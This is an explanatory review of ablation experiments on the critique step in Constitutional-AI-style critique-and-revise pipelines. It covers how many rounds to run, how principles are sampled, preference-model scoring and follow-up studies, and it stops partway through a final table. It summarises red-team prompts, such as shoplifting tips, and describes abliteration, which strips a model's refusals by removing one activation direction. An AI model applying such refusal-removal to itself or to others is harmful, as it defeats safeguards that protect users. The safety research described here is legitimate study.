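# Ablations of the critique step in critique-and-revise pipelines: direct revision, number of rounds and sampling of principles

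## What does a critique-and-revise pipeline do, and which parts can be removed?

In a critique-and-revise pipeline, a language model answers a prompt, critiques its answer against a stated principle, and then rewrites the answer to improve it. Some developers run these steps while a system is serving users. Others run them beforehand and train a model on the improved answers. The best-known pipeline comes from *Constitutional AI*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used it to train an assistant to be less harmful without asking people to label harmful answers.

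An ablation is an experiment that removes or varies one part of a system and holds the rest fixed, to see what that part contributes. Bai and colleagues ran three short ablations on their pipeline. One dropped the critique, one changed the number of rounds, and one changed the number of principles.

### One round, step by step

In the paper's worked example, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model complies, recommending a fictitious app called VeryEasyHack. The pipeline then appends a pre-written request to identify specific ways in which the last response is harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal. The model writes a critique saying that hacking into someone else's wifi invades their privacy and is possibly illegal. The pipeline then appends a pre-written request to rewrite the response without any such content. In its revision, the model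 says that hacking into the neighbor's wifi would invade their privacy, advises strongly against it, and warns of legal trouble.

Both points in the new answer also appear in the critique. The legal point could have come from the revision request, which contains the word "illegal". Privacy is not in either request; it first appears in the critique and carries over into the revision. A capable model might have mentioned privacy without writing a critique first, and the critique ablation tests whether this happens in general.

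At the end of the round, Bai and colleagues placed the revised answer after the original request. This pair has the same form as the one they started with, so the same steps can run on it again. In the second round, the first revision takes the place of the model's original answer, and the context no longer contains the first answer or the first critique.

A four-round sample in the paper's appendix shows that a later round can undo what an earlier one added. The user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the first answer gives shoplifting tips. The first revision advises against theft and mentions food banks and assistance programs. According to the second critique, that answer is perfect, and the second revision barely changes it. The third critique is that the answer should say more about illegality and discourage theft more strongly, and the third revision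 opens by saying that theft is illegal and unethical. The fourth critique is that frank discussion of illegality may be too intense for young children, and the final answer no longer mentions the law. One of the paper's principles concerns suitability for young children, and it was presumably the one drawn for the fourth round.

### The setting in *Constitutional AI*

A single helpful-only model wrote the answers, critiques and revisions. Anthropic had trained it by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Here, people compared the answers only for helpfulness. Such a model tends to go along with harmful requests, so its answers contain harmful content for the revisions to remove. It also follows instructions well enough to critique and rewrite them.

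A principle in this stage is a pair of instructions, one for the critique and one for the revision, that name what to look for and remove. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles, in a way they describe as ad hoc. Many cover harm in general and differ mostly in wording. Others are narrower, such as those on gender bias, on advice that could assist a crime, and on whether the answer sounds like a sensitive friend or therapist. The pipeline drew one of the 16 at random for each round of each prompt, independently of earlier draws.

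The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, or the reverse. Bai and colleagues addressed this with few-shot prompting, placing worked examples of critiques and revisions, all in the same format, before the live conversation. In two of the five examples printed in the appendix, the critique approves of the answer and the revision repeats it word for word, so the examples also show that an answer can be left unchanged.

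The prompts came from red teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into harmful output. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of them and a pretrained model generated another 140,335, for 182,831 in all. For each prompt, the helpful-only model produced four critique-revision pairs. It always sampled at temperature 1, which leaves the model's word probabilities unaltered, so a second run on the same prompt would usually give different text.

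Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, according to the paper's methods section, although its overview mentions only the final revisions. To preserve helpfulness, they mixed in ordinary answers from the helpful-only model, two for each of 135,296 helpfulness prompts. The resulting model, SL-CAI, was the starting point for a later stage of reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning data pair each prompt with a revision and leave out the critiques, so a critique can affect SL-CAI only by changing the revisions that come after it.

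Replications do not always keep these details. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025), which applies the method to Llama 3 8B, fine-tunes only on the final revisions. It also appears to draw the rules for the critique and the revision separately, whereas Bai and colleagues kept the two instructions paired. With separate draws, the critique may address one kind of harm and the revision another, which would give the critique less chance to influence the result.

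### Two variants in notation

Let x be the prompt, y the current answer, c a critique and y′ the revised answer. Write C for the critic and R for the refiner; in *Constitutional AI* they are one model under different instructions. The two variants are then:

- Critiqued revision: y′ = R(x, y, c), with c = C(x, y)
- Direct revision: y′ = R(x, y)

C and R also depend on the principle. In each round t from 1 to n, the full pipeline with critiques computes a critique cₜ = C(x, yₜ₋₁; pₜ) and then a revised answer yₜ = R(x, yₜ₋₁, cₜ; pₜ), where y₀ is the first answer and pₜ is the principle drawn at round t.

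Dropping c removes the critique instruction as well as the model's critique. A few of the 16 critique instructions contain guidance that the paired revision instructions lack. In one pair, the critique instruction is to consider whether the user is deliberately baiting the assistant into harmful content, while the revision instruction is only to avoid saying anything harmful. For most of the 16, though, the revision instruction covers much the same harms as the critique instruction, so a direct revision still has specific harms to address.

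In other pipelines, the critique is harder to remove. In the templates of *Beyond Preferences* (2026), the critic receives one principle and returns a rationale with a list of required changes. The reviser must improve the answer using only that critique, without seeing the principle. If the critique were removed, the reviser would have little guidance beyond a general instruction to refuse unsafe requests and keep the answer short. A fair direct variant would have to move the principle into the revision prompt, so the experimenter would be changing what the reviser is told about the principle as well as removing the critique.

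Direct revision takes one generation call per round, while critique and revision takes two. Both variants also need one call for the first answer, so n rounds take 1 + n calls without critiques and 1 + 2n with them. For four rounds, the totals are five and nine.

Running four rounds on all 182,831 red-team prompts required 731,324 critiques, four ninths of the roughly 1.65 million texts the pipeline generated for those prompts. Direct revision would have needed about 914,000 texts. The nine calls per prompt used for four critiqued rounds would be enough for eight direct rounds. Calls are only a rough measure of compute, because texts differ in length and a critiqued revision has to process the critique as well as the answer. Still, critiques were a large share of the work, and in the paper's own test they made no noticeable difference for large models.

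### What a preference model score means

In these ablations, Bai and colleagues scored the revisions with a preference model (PM) instead of asking people to compare them. A PM is trained on human comparisons and assigns a single number to an answer. A higher harmlessness score predicts that people would judge the answer less harmful.

The comparisons used to train such a model come from red-teaming sessions described in an earlier Anthropic paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). A crowdworker tries to get a language model to produce harmful text, sees two candidate replies at each turn, and picks the more harmful one. The other reply is treated as the better one, so training raises its score relative to the reply the crowdworker picked.

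The training loss determines what a difference in score means. For one pair of replies with scores r_good and r_bad, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), also from Anthropic, gives the loss as log(1 + e^(r_bad − r_good)). This is the negative logarithm of 1/(1 + e^−(r_good − r_bad)), so minimizing the loss fits that expression as the probability that people prefer the better reply. If two replies to the same prompt differ in score by d, the model therefore predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring one with probability 1/(1 + e^−d).

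The 2022 paper also converts PM scores into Elo points, the rating scale used in chess, at about 174 points per unit.

| Score difference d | Predicted preference for the higher-scoring answer | Approximate Elo difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 17 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 87 |
| 1 | 73% | 174 |
| 2 | 88% | 348 |

Near a score difference of zero, the curve is almost straight, and each 0.1 of difference changes the preference rate by about 2.5 percentage points. A gap of 0.1 between two curves on a plot may therefore look consistent and still correspond to a preference close to 50%. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to every score would leave it unchanged. This means that neither a single score nor a ratio of scores has any meaning on its own.

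Converting an average gain in score to a predicted preference gives an approximation, which gets worse when the gains are uneven. Suppose that revision raises the score by 2 on half of the prompts and by nothing on the other half. The mean gain is 1, which converts to 73%, but the mean of the two predicted preferences (88% and 50%) is 69%. The conversion also assumes that the PM's probabilities match human choices, which Bai and colleagues warn is less true at high scores.

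### Three ablations, and three meanings of "many principles"

In terms of the notation above, the ablations are:

- **Critique.** Compare R(x, y, c) with R(x, y), leaving the principles and the number of rounds alone.
- **Rounds.** Vary n from 0, which is the first answer, up to 4, with the critiques in place.
- **Principles.** Vary the size of the principle pool, while still drawing one principle at each round.

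It is fairly clear what varying the critique or the number of rounds means, but varying the number of principles is ambiguous because researchers have built pipelines with "many principles" in quite different senses.

In *Constitutional AI*, adding principles enlarges the pool they are sampled from. The model still works with one principle at a time, so the prompt gets no longer, but each principle comes up less often. With 16 principles in the pool and 731,324 critiqued revisions, each principle was used for about 45,700 of them.

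A pipeline can also put several principles in one prompt. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the model an entire constitution when it writes the first answer, and again when it evaluates and revises that answer. The model rates the answer from 1 to 5 on each principle and revises it only if a rating falls below a threshold of 3. One further call then produces the critique and revision together, so a prompt takes two calls if the answer passes and three if it fails. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines this design with random sampling. To build training examples, the researchers drew between 8 and 15 principles from a pool of 125 and conditioned the answer on all the principles drawn. Random sampling can also be left out. For *Statutory AI* (2026), the researchers chose articles of the penal code by hand for each category of harm, and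 the model critiques and revises its answer against the articles for the relevant category.

Finally, "many principles" can mean using different principles in successive rounds, as in the grocery-store sample, where the instruction about children seems to have reversed the effect of the previous round. In *Constitutional AI*, this variety is a by-product of drawing principles at random. If all 16 principles are equally likely, four independent draws give four different principles for about two thirds of prompts, and the average is 3.6 different principles per prompt. With only one principle in the pool, every round repeats the same instruction.

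Enlarging the pool in that pipeline therefore adds variety both across the dataset and within each sequence of rounds. To separate these effects, an experimenter could draw one principle per prompt and keep it for all four rounds, which would vary the principles only across the dataset, or run the same four principles in the same order on every prompt, which would vary them only within the sequence. Bai and colleagues report neither experiment. Their ablation also doesn't show what happens when a model has to satisfy fifteen principles in a single rewrite, because it draws principles one at a time, and principles in the same prompt can conflict and leave less room for each other in the answer.

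## Does a written critique make revisions more harmless than direct rewriting?

Bai and colleagues found that a written critique made revisions more harmless for small models but made almost no difference for large ones. They report this test in one figure and a short section of the paper. No harmlessness study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated it with the principle held fixed, though several address the question less directly.

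### One result, described three ways

Bai and colleagues compared revisions written after a critique with revisions written without one at each model size. A single 52-billion-parameter preference model, trained on harmlessness comparisons, scored all the revisions, so the scores are comparable across sizes.

The paper describes the result in three places:

| Where | Small models | Large models |
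| --- | --- | --- |
| List of contributions | Critiques improve harmlessness | The same claim, with no mention of size |
| Section on whether critiques are necessary | Critiqued revisions score better | No noticeable difference |
| Figure caption | Critiqued revisions generally score higher | Similar scores, with critiques always slightly better |

All three descriptions would fit a gap that favors critiques at almost every model size and shrinks as the models grow. In the caption, "always" refers to the gap's direction, while "noticeable" in the section refers to how large the gap is. The list of contributions gives only the direction, so someone who read no further would overestimate how much critiques matter for a 52B model.

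Such a gap can be too small for people to notice. A hypothetical gap of 0.1 for the largest model would predict a preference of 52.5%. Distinguishing that from 50% would take about 3,100 human comparisons, at a 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Bai and colleagues collected 8,135 comparisons for their main harmlessness results, spread over 24 versions of their models. A PM can score as many revisions as an experimenter generates, so it can detect differences that a human test of ordinary size would miss.

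The PM itself could also produce a steady gap. If it gives higher scores to some feature of critiqued revisions, such as a sterner or more evasive tone, it will do so at every model size. The section doesn't report the number of prompts or a margin of error. So for the largest models, "always slightly better" is weak evidence that people would see any improvement.

The most likely reason the gap shrinks is that the task is easy for a large model. The first answers often contain blatant harm, and the revision instruction already lists the kinds of harm to remove. The first revision almost always removed most of it, which leaves little for a critique to add.

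In the same paper, Bai and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning significantly helped larger models on a different task, which was to answer 438 questions asking which of two answers was better. They wrote 217 of those questions to be harder than an earlier set, mostly as subtle tests of harmlessness. The benefit of writing something down first may therefore depend on how hard the harm is to spot, as well as on model size.

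The test also measures only the revisions, not the models trained on them. Bai and colleagues trained their SL-CAI models on critiqued revisions and report no model trained on direct revisions. It is unknown whether a small difference in the harmlessness of the training data would remain after fine-tuning and then a stage of reinforcement learning that changes the model's behavior much more.

### What the 52B model's critiques got wrong

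When Bai and colleagues read samples from the 52B model, they found some reasonable critiques and many inaccurate or overstated ones. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the first answers. The paper does not report how many critiques were wrong.

The grocery-store sample shows how a poor critique can accompany a harmless revision. The first critique's main point is correct: the answer gives practical advice on committing a crime. Its weakest point, that stealing candy and gum can harm lower-income communities and store employees, is a stretch. The first revision mentions neither group. Its most useful part is the suggestion of food banks and assistance programs, which the critique never brings up. The critique's reference to lower-income communities may have led the model to suggest them, or the model might have done so anyway. Only a set of direct revisions of the same answer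 could settle this.

The second critique approves of the answer and describes it correctly. The third is plainly wrong to call for a statement that theft is illegal, because the first sentence of the answer already includes one. It also calls for stronger discouragement, although the answer already "strongly" advises against theft. The third revision follows the critique anyway. It moves the word "illegal" nearer the front, adds that theft harms other people and the thief, and closes with a plea not to commit a crime.

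The fourth critique has three faults:

- It worries about young children, though nothing in the user's question suggests a child.
- It objects to a discussion of legal consequences, though the answer says only that theft is illegal and a crime.
- It asks for a mention of assistance programs, which the answer already contains.

The revision complies again.

The first critique was right about the main problem, and the shoplifting tips disappeared in that round. The worst errors in the critiques came in the third and fourth rounds, when no dangerous advice was left and they could only change wording and emphasis. Such changes would probably have little effect on a harmlessness score, so critiqued and direct revisions can have similar average scores even if the critiques change the text a good deal.

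The sample doesn't prove that the critiques caused those changes, either. In the fourth round, the paired revision instruction probably asked for something suitable for children too, so a direct revision might also have dropped the law.

### Does an inaccurate critique make the process more transparent?

Bai and colleagues kept the critiques for their main results because critiques may make the model's reasoning more transparent and may help models find subtler harms or unintended consequences.

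An inaccurate critique can still help explain a revision, provided that the revision really depends on it. The fourth critique in the grocery sample describes the answer poorly, but it gives a likely reason why the final version no longer mentions the law. The first critique is right about the main harm but gives no reason for mentioning food banks.

For large models, the ablation casts doubt on whether the revision depends on the critique. If a 52B model removes harm about equally well without a critique, the critique may just describe changes the model would have made anyway. This isn't conclusive, because a model could rely on a critique when it has one and revise in some other way when it doesn't. An experimenter could test this by substituting a critique of a different problem and checking whether the revision changes.

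Even so, the critiques were useful to Bai and colleagues, who learned from reading them that the model often misjudged its own answers. Under direct revision, an error like the one in the third round would have left only a slightly sterner answer, with no sign that the model had misread anything. This is a good reason to keep critiques, at least in a sample large enough to inspect, but a weaker reason to generate one in every round for every prompt, because nobody will read most of them.

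Bai and colleagues also claim more broadly that feedback in natural language is more transparent and easier to improve than a large dataset of human preference labels. Direct revision keeps much of this advantage, since its principle is still a written instruction that anyone can read and edit. But it removes the critiques, which Bai and colleagues suggest improving with a small number of very good human demonstrations.

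A post on the forum LessWrong, *model driven feedback could amplify alignment failures*, argues that training a model on its own outputs may reinforce its existing faults, but grants that experiments up to then had found more benefit than harm. A comment under the post quotes Anthropic's passage about inaccurate critiques and remarks that Anthropic seems to have noticed something like this without worrying much about it.

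The worry applies to critiques only indirectly, because SL-CAI never trains on them. A wrong critique matters only when the model follows it in the revision, as seems to have happened twice in the grocery sample. Dropping the critique would prevent this, but the model would still learn from its own revisions, and the developers would lose a record of its mistakes.

*Constitution or Collapse?* describes a fault that grew in this way. Many of Llama 3 8B's final revisions contained repeated emojis, and the model trained on them began repeating whole closing sentences. The paper traces the problem to the revisions but doesn't connect it to the critiques.

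The post favors keeping people at the center and, as a middle ground, cites work in which a model writes critiques and a person makes the final judgment. A person can ignore a bad critique, but the refiner in the grocery sample acted on every objection, including the mistaken ones. The accuracy of the critique therefore matters more in a fully automated pipeline.

The argument about subtle harms is harder to assess, because an average score over red-team prompts could easily hide the benefit. If critiques raised the score by a full point on 2% of prompts and did nothing on the rest, the average gap would be 0.02, which converts to a predicted preference of 50.5%. The slight advantage that remains for large models could reflect a gain of this kind. Bai and colleagues suggest that critiques may help with subtle harms, but they report no test on prompts chosen for such harms.

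### Where the process fails in small open models

If critiques help small models most, it matters whether small models can write good ones. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (Chacón Menke and Tan, 2025) studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Three were ordinary instruction-following models (Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B). The fourth, R1-Llama, is a Llama model that learned from the larger DeepSeek-R1 to reason before answering.

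These models normally refuse many harmful requests, and a refusal leaves nothing to revise. Chacón Menke and Tan therefore used abliteration, which suppresses refusals by removing a single direction from a model's internal activations. They took 90 prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, with 15 from each of six categories. Each model answered the prompts, critiqued each answer and revised it once.

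The two Llama-based models improved most, and R1-Llama produced no harmful revisions in several categories. Its results also varied less than those of Llama-3.1, with a standard deviation of 31.6% against 49.0%. But each category had only 15 prompts, and a model with a true failure rate of 18% would have about a 5% chance of producing 15 harmless revisions in a row.

The failures arose at different steps:

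- **Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5** mostly failed to detect harm in the critique. Some of their critiques even suggested ways to improve the harmful answer.
- **Llama-3.1** often identified the problem, but its revision added warnings and kept the harmful content.
- **R1-Llama** failed sometimes in one way and sometimes in the other.

This identifies where the failures occur, but every revision in the study followed a critique, so the study cannot show whether these models would have done better or worse by rewriting directly.

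The missing comparison would be especially informative for Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5. The revision prompt told the model to refuse politely if the question itself was harmful, so a model that had missed the harm in its critique could still catch it when revising, but these models often didn't. They may have been unable to recognize the harm at either step, in which case a direct revision would have failed too. Or an approving critique may have led them to leave the answer alone, and then direct revision would have been safer. Llama-3.1's weak step was the revision, since it often kept the harmful content even when the critique was correct.

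Chacón Menke and Tan attribute the differences partly to model architecture, but abliteration may explain some of them. On a test that asks whether everyday actions are morally acceptable, Qwen-2.5 fell from 73.7% to 53.7% after abliteration, close to the 50% expected from guessing. It almost always answered "no" when asked whether something was wrong. But its score on multiple-choice questions about offensive content barely changed, from 74.0% to 74.1%. The model evidently kept some ability to recognize harm that didn't show when the question took another form. It might have recognized more harm with a critique prompt closer to multiple choice.

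Gemma-2 is more puzzling because its critiques missed more harm than those of Llama-3.1 and R1-Llama, even though it still scored 71.8% on the morality test after abliteration, well above their 59.4% and 56.2%. Gemma-2 also wrote its critiques without the system prompt that the other three models received, a standing instruction to act as an ethical evaluator. It has no built-in support for system prompts, and putting the same text at the start of the user's message led to more harmful answers, so Chacón Menke and Tan left it out.

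They also suggest that R1-Llama did better than Llama-3.1 because it reasons before answering. If so, reasoning models complicate the ablation, because they can criticize their earlier answer in their reasoning before writing the revision, even when nobody has asked for a critique. Removing the critique step would then remove only the separate, written critique, and an experimenter would also have to switch off the reasoning to remove the criticism.

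A sample in *Constitution or Collapse?* shows that a small model can also write a useful critique even when it starts badly. The user asks which bank robbers were most effective at getting away with it, and the first answer lists some. In its critique, the model first finds no offensive content, then objects that the question comes close to glorifying crime. The revision stresses the seriousness of robbery. Across the whole pipeline, the share of harmful prompts that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. However, the pipeline also included a round of preference training judged by GPT-4o, and the paper has no direct-revision variant, so it is unclear how much the critique contributed.

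### The nearest comparisons since 2022

*CARE* (2025) varies something close to the critique. Its system intervenes while a model is still writing, rolls back part of the output and has the model write an introspective passage. The prompt for that passage contains an instruction to critique the output and a fixed opening phrase. Either one alone reduced harmful responses significantly compared with the baseline, and the two together worked best. This supports the idea that asking for self-criticism can improve safety, but the experiment compares ways of prompting introspection rather than critiqued and direct rewrites.

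Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2025), in *RedDebate*, come closer. They mainly studied debate between several models, but they also tested models working alone. In self-revision, a model reviews and revises its own answer over several rounds with no outside guidance. In self-critique, which they base on Constitutional AI, it revises according to written rules drawn at random. They turned off the models' reasoning modes where they could, which keeps those models from criticizing their answers in hidden reasoning. They used LlamaGuard, a model trained to classify unsafe text, to judge the answers.

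The table gives the percentage of answers judged unsafe. HarmBench consists of direct harmful requests, while CoSafe contains dialogues in which the harm is less direct.

| Model | HarmBench, self-revision | HarmBench, self-critique | CoSafe, self-revision | CoSafe, self-critique |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 48.5 | 23.3 | 8.3 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.1 | 10.8 | 6.8 | 12.8 |
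| Phi-3.5-mini | 31.0 | 12.0 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 29.1 | 8.1 | 9.2 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.8 | 8.5 | 6.4 | 9.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 43.2 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 13.1 |

On HarmBench, self-critique had a much lower error rate than self-revision for all six models. Part of the gap may come from how the averages were calculated. Asad and colleagues define the error rate over all rounds, which for self-revision would normally include the first answer. For the last three models in the table, 44.4% of answers were unsafe when the models answered only once. If such answers made up a third of the self-critique average, it would be at least 14.8%, but it was 8.3%. So the self-critique figure either leaves out the first answer or starts from one that already had some guidance. Excluding first answers from the self-revision average too would lower it from 37.0% to about 33%, still 25 points above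 self-critique.

The larger problem is that self-critique and self-revision differ in more than the critique. Self-revision is a form of intrinsic self-correction, in which the model gets no principles, only a general instruction to improve its answer. The direct revision in *Constitutional AI*, by contrast, followed an instruction that named the harms to remove. Asad and colleagues present self-critique as self-revision with explicit guidance added, and their main text doesn't specify a separate written critique. A fair ablation would need a third condition, in which the model receives the principles and rewrites its answer without first writing a critique.

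The rules may well account for most of the improvement on HarmBench. Bai and colleagues named the harms in both of their conditions and found almost no difference for large models, as one would expect if naming the harm produces most of the improvement. But the models in *RedDebate* have 3 to 12 billion parameters, and a critique might still help models of that size.

On CoSafe, self-critique did worse than self-revision for four of the six models. Averaged over each group of three models, it also did worse than a single unrevised answer, at 8.1% against 7.4% for the first group and 11.2% against 8.1% for the second. CoSafe covers the less direct harms, where a critique might be expected to help most, so these results don't support the idea that critiques uncover subtler harms. The cause may be a poor fit between the rules and the dialogues rather than a fault in self-criticism.

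## Does a written critique improve revisions on other tasks?

Researchers have compared revisions with and without a critique on planning, programming, mathematics and writing tasks, and the critique usually helped. The benefit ranges from one or two extra problems solved to about ten percentage points. Its size depends on how capable the refiner is, and probably also on how much information about what to fix is already in the revision instruction.

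### Specific, generic and no feedback

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *SELF-REFINE*. One model answers, writes feedback on its answer and rewrites it, for up to four rounds. The worked examples in the prompt show feedback that points to a particular phrase or line and proposes a concrete change. The researchers compared this specific feedback with generic feedback, and with no feedback but repeated rewriting.

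| Task | Model | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code optimization | ChatGPT | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Sentiment reversal | ChatGPT | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Acronym generation | GPT-3.5 | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

The code score is the percentage of programs that the model sped up. The other two scores are preference rates, for which a judge compares outputs and picks the better rewritten review or the better acronym.

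Generic feedback is the column closest to the direct revision in *Constitutional AI*. On the coding task, for example, it can be a request to make the code more efficient, which names the kind of fault without locating it. Anthropic's revision instructions do the same for harm. Specific feedback scored higher than generic feedback by 1.5 points on code, 2.4 on acronyms and 12 on sentiment reversal. The coding dataset has 1,000 programs, so 1.5 points is about 15 programs, a difference that chance could easily produce.

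The zero for sentiment reversal is hard to interpret. Madaan and colleagues report only that the task fails without feedback. A score of exactly zero suggests that the rewriting failed completely, perhaps because the model had no instruction about which way to change the review. If so, the score is weak evidence about how well direct revision works with a clear instruction.

Mathematics was the exception among their seven tasks. The full loop raised accuracy on grade-school word problems by at most 0.2 points, because the model rarely found anything wrong. For 94% of the problems, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When the researchers used the correct answers to decide which solutions needed revising, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 64.1% to 68.9% and GPT-4's from 92.9% to 93.8%.

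They also read 35 failed refinements from the coding and mathematics tasks. The feedback misidentified where the error was in 33% of them and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%. The refiner mishandled good feedback in only 6%. In a third of 35 successful cases, the refiner fixed the answer even though the feedback was partly wrong.

Vicuna-13B, a weaker open model trained on conversations, often couldn't produce feedback in the required format. Even when the researchers supplied the feedback, Vicuna often repeated its old answer or invented a conversation. So poor critiques held back the strong models of 2023, but Vicuna also struggled to revise.

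### Changing the size of one role at a time

Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, varied the size of the generator, the critic or the refiner in each experiment and kept the other two at the largest size. They used six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion. Every pipeline ran for one round, and the models always chose the most likely next word, so sampling added no randomness.

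The five benchmarks cover different kinds of work:

- **Meeting Planning:** schedule meetings around travel times and people's availability. A plan counts only if it breaks no constraint.
- **CNN/DailyMail:** summarize a news article. The score is the share of reference highlights that the summary covers.
- **ZebraLogic:** solve a logic grid puzzle. The score is the share of cells filled in correctly.
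- **PIE:** speed up a program without changing what it does.
- **CollaboSentGen:** write a missing sentence in a short story, using given keywords. GPT-4 rates how well it fits.

The next table shows the gap between the best and worst scores as the model in each role changes size. Gaps are in percentage points, except for CollaboSentGen, where they are in points of GPT-4's rating.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 generator | Qwen3 critic | Qwen3 refiner | Gemma 3 generator | Gemma 3 critic | Gemma 3 refiner |
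| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meeting Planning | 16.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 | 24.0 | 8.0 | 34.0 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 10.0 | 8.0 | 23.4 | 25.1 | 6.3 | 16.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 8.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 | 27.6 | 5.8 | 17.5 |
| PIE | 28.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 | 37.5 | 5.0 | 17.0 |
| CollaboSentGen | 2.8 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 4.4 |

The critic's size made the least difference in all ten rows of results. The refiner's size always mattered most for Qwen3, but for Gemma 3 the generator's size mattered more than the refiner's on three of the five benchmarks.

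Yang and colleagues then removed the critic, had the refiner rewrite the answer directly, and compared this with a pipeline that used the smallest Qwen3 critic (0.6B).

| Benchmark | Average gain from a 0.6B critic, over generator sizes | Average gain from a 0.6B critic, over refiner sizes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meeting Planning | +9.7 | +10.3 |
| CNN/DailyMail | +4.6 | +5.2 |
| ZebraLogic | +8.0 | +7.9 |
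| PIE | +9.0 | +11.1 |
| CollaboSentGen | +3.7 | +4.0 |

Even a tiny critic added between 4.6 and 11.1 points on the four benchmarks scored in percentages. These gains are much clearer than those in *SELF-REFINE*.

Critic size had a small effect overall, but a better critic was still worth several points on some tasks. On CNN/DailyMail, the gap between the best and worst critic was 8 points, more than the gain from adding the smallest one. On Meeting Planning, the two were about equal. A developer who can run only one large model should still use it as the refiner.

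The result for CollaboSentGen is odd because removing a 0.6B critic lowered scores by 3.7 points on average, while the gap between the best and worst generator was only 2.8. Direct revision may have made many of the sentences worse, in which case part of the critique's advantage is that it prevented damage. The paper doesn't report how direct revisions compare with the first answers or print the prompt for direct revision. If that prompt was vaguer than the one used with critiques, the reported gains from critique would be too large.

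The models could also write at most 700 tokens per output. A refiner that must return a full plan within that limit has few tokens left to check the old plan first, while a separate critique has its own output for that check.

### Does a large refiner still gain from a critique?

Bai and colleagues found no noticeable benefit from critiques in their largest models, so the gain for a large refiner matters most here. Yang and colleagues define the gain separately for each refiner size but report only the average over all six. Small refiners could account for most of that average gain, so it can't by itself contradict the earlier finding.

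The average over generator sizes is more informative because the refiner stays fixed. In the main experiments, the refiner was 32B. If it was also 32B in this comparison, it gained 4.6 to 9.7 percentage points from a 0.6B critic, which would be hard to reconcile with the idea that critiques help only small refiners.

But this figure averages over generators as small as 0.6B, whose first answers contain more mistakes to find. In *Constitutional AI*, the same large model wrote and revised the answer, so the matching case here would be a 32B generator with a 32B refiner. If the critique gained nothing in that case, the other five generators would need an average gain of 11.6 points on Meeting Planning to produce the reported 9.7, which is quite possible. So critiques can help a large model fix a weak model's answers, but it remains unclear how much they help it fix its own.

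### Why a small critic was nearly as good

The researchers graded 50 critiques from the 0.6B critic and 50 from the 32B critic on each benchmark, using a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 5 means correct and complete, 4 means correct with omissions, 3 means imperfect but not misleading, and 1 or 2 means misleading. On ZebraLogic, 32 of the 0.6B critic's critiques (64%) and 35 of the 32B critic's (70%) scored 3 or more.

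The large critic's main advantage was that it found more errors. In one Meeting Planning example, the plan gives Ronald 60 minutes instead of the required 75 and starts Nancy's meeting before she is available. The 0.6B critic found only the first error, while the 32B critic found both. A plan with any error scores zero, so a refiner given the smaller critic's feedback has to find the second error itself. A 32B refiner may often do so, because lengthening Ronald's meeting already requires it to rework the schedule.

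The prompts contain some evidence that a critique can help without being accurate. In the worked example given to the PIE critic, the optimized program already counts all the values in one pass, but the critique is still a complaint about a slow counting call that appears only in the original program. The critic is therefore learning from an inaccurate critique. Yet PIE shows some of the largest gains from critiques, at 9.0 and 11.1 points. Perhaps the critiques there helped mainly by prompting a search for a faster method.

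### When the refiner makes things worse

With Qwen3-32B in the fixed roles, 12 of the 30 combinations of benchmark and refiner size scored below the first answer. The 0.6B refiner did so on all five benchmarks, and refiners of 14B or larger never did. When Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment, scores fell below the first answer in 9 of 30 combinations with a 14B model in the fixed roles, 8 of 30 with an 8B model in those roles, and 8 of 20 with Gemma 3.

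They then read 50 cases in which the 0.6B refiner had spoiled an answer from a 32B generator after a critique from a 32B critic. In 41 of them, the critique was not misleading, but the 0.6B refiner changed correct parts of the answer while trying to apply it. In the other nine, the critique was misleading and the 0.6B refiner followed it, while the 32B refiner ignored it.

Madaan and colleagues traced 94% of failures to the feedback, which looks like the opposite result, but the two groups picked their cases differently. Yang and colleagues included a case only if the 32B refiner did better with the same critique. Their 41 cases show that a good critique is not enough for a weak refiner, but they can't show how often critiques are to blame in general, because the rule leaves out any critique bad enough to mislead both refiners.

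### Removing the critique from a mathematics pipeline

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) tests the critique inside a larger system. For each problem, a model writes eight solutions and refines each of them for four rounds. In every round it continues or rewrites the solution, critiques the result and corrects it. The system then picks the most common of the eight final answers. The ablation removes the critique and keeps the other steps, so the model still rewrites each solution twice per round.

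The paper reports percentages, but several of the benchmarks are small, so the number of problems solved better shows how strong the evidence is. Scores on the AMC, an American school competition, are mostly multiples of 2.5%, which fits a set of 40 problems. AIME, a harder competition from the same series, has 30 problems a year.

| Benchmark | Problems | 7B, no critique | 7B, critique | 1.5B, no critique | 1.5B, critique |
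| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
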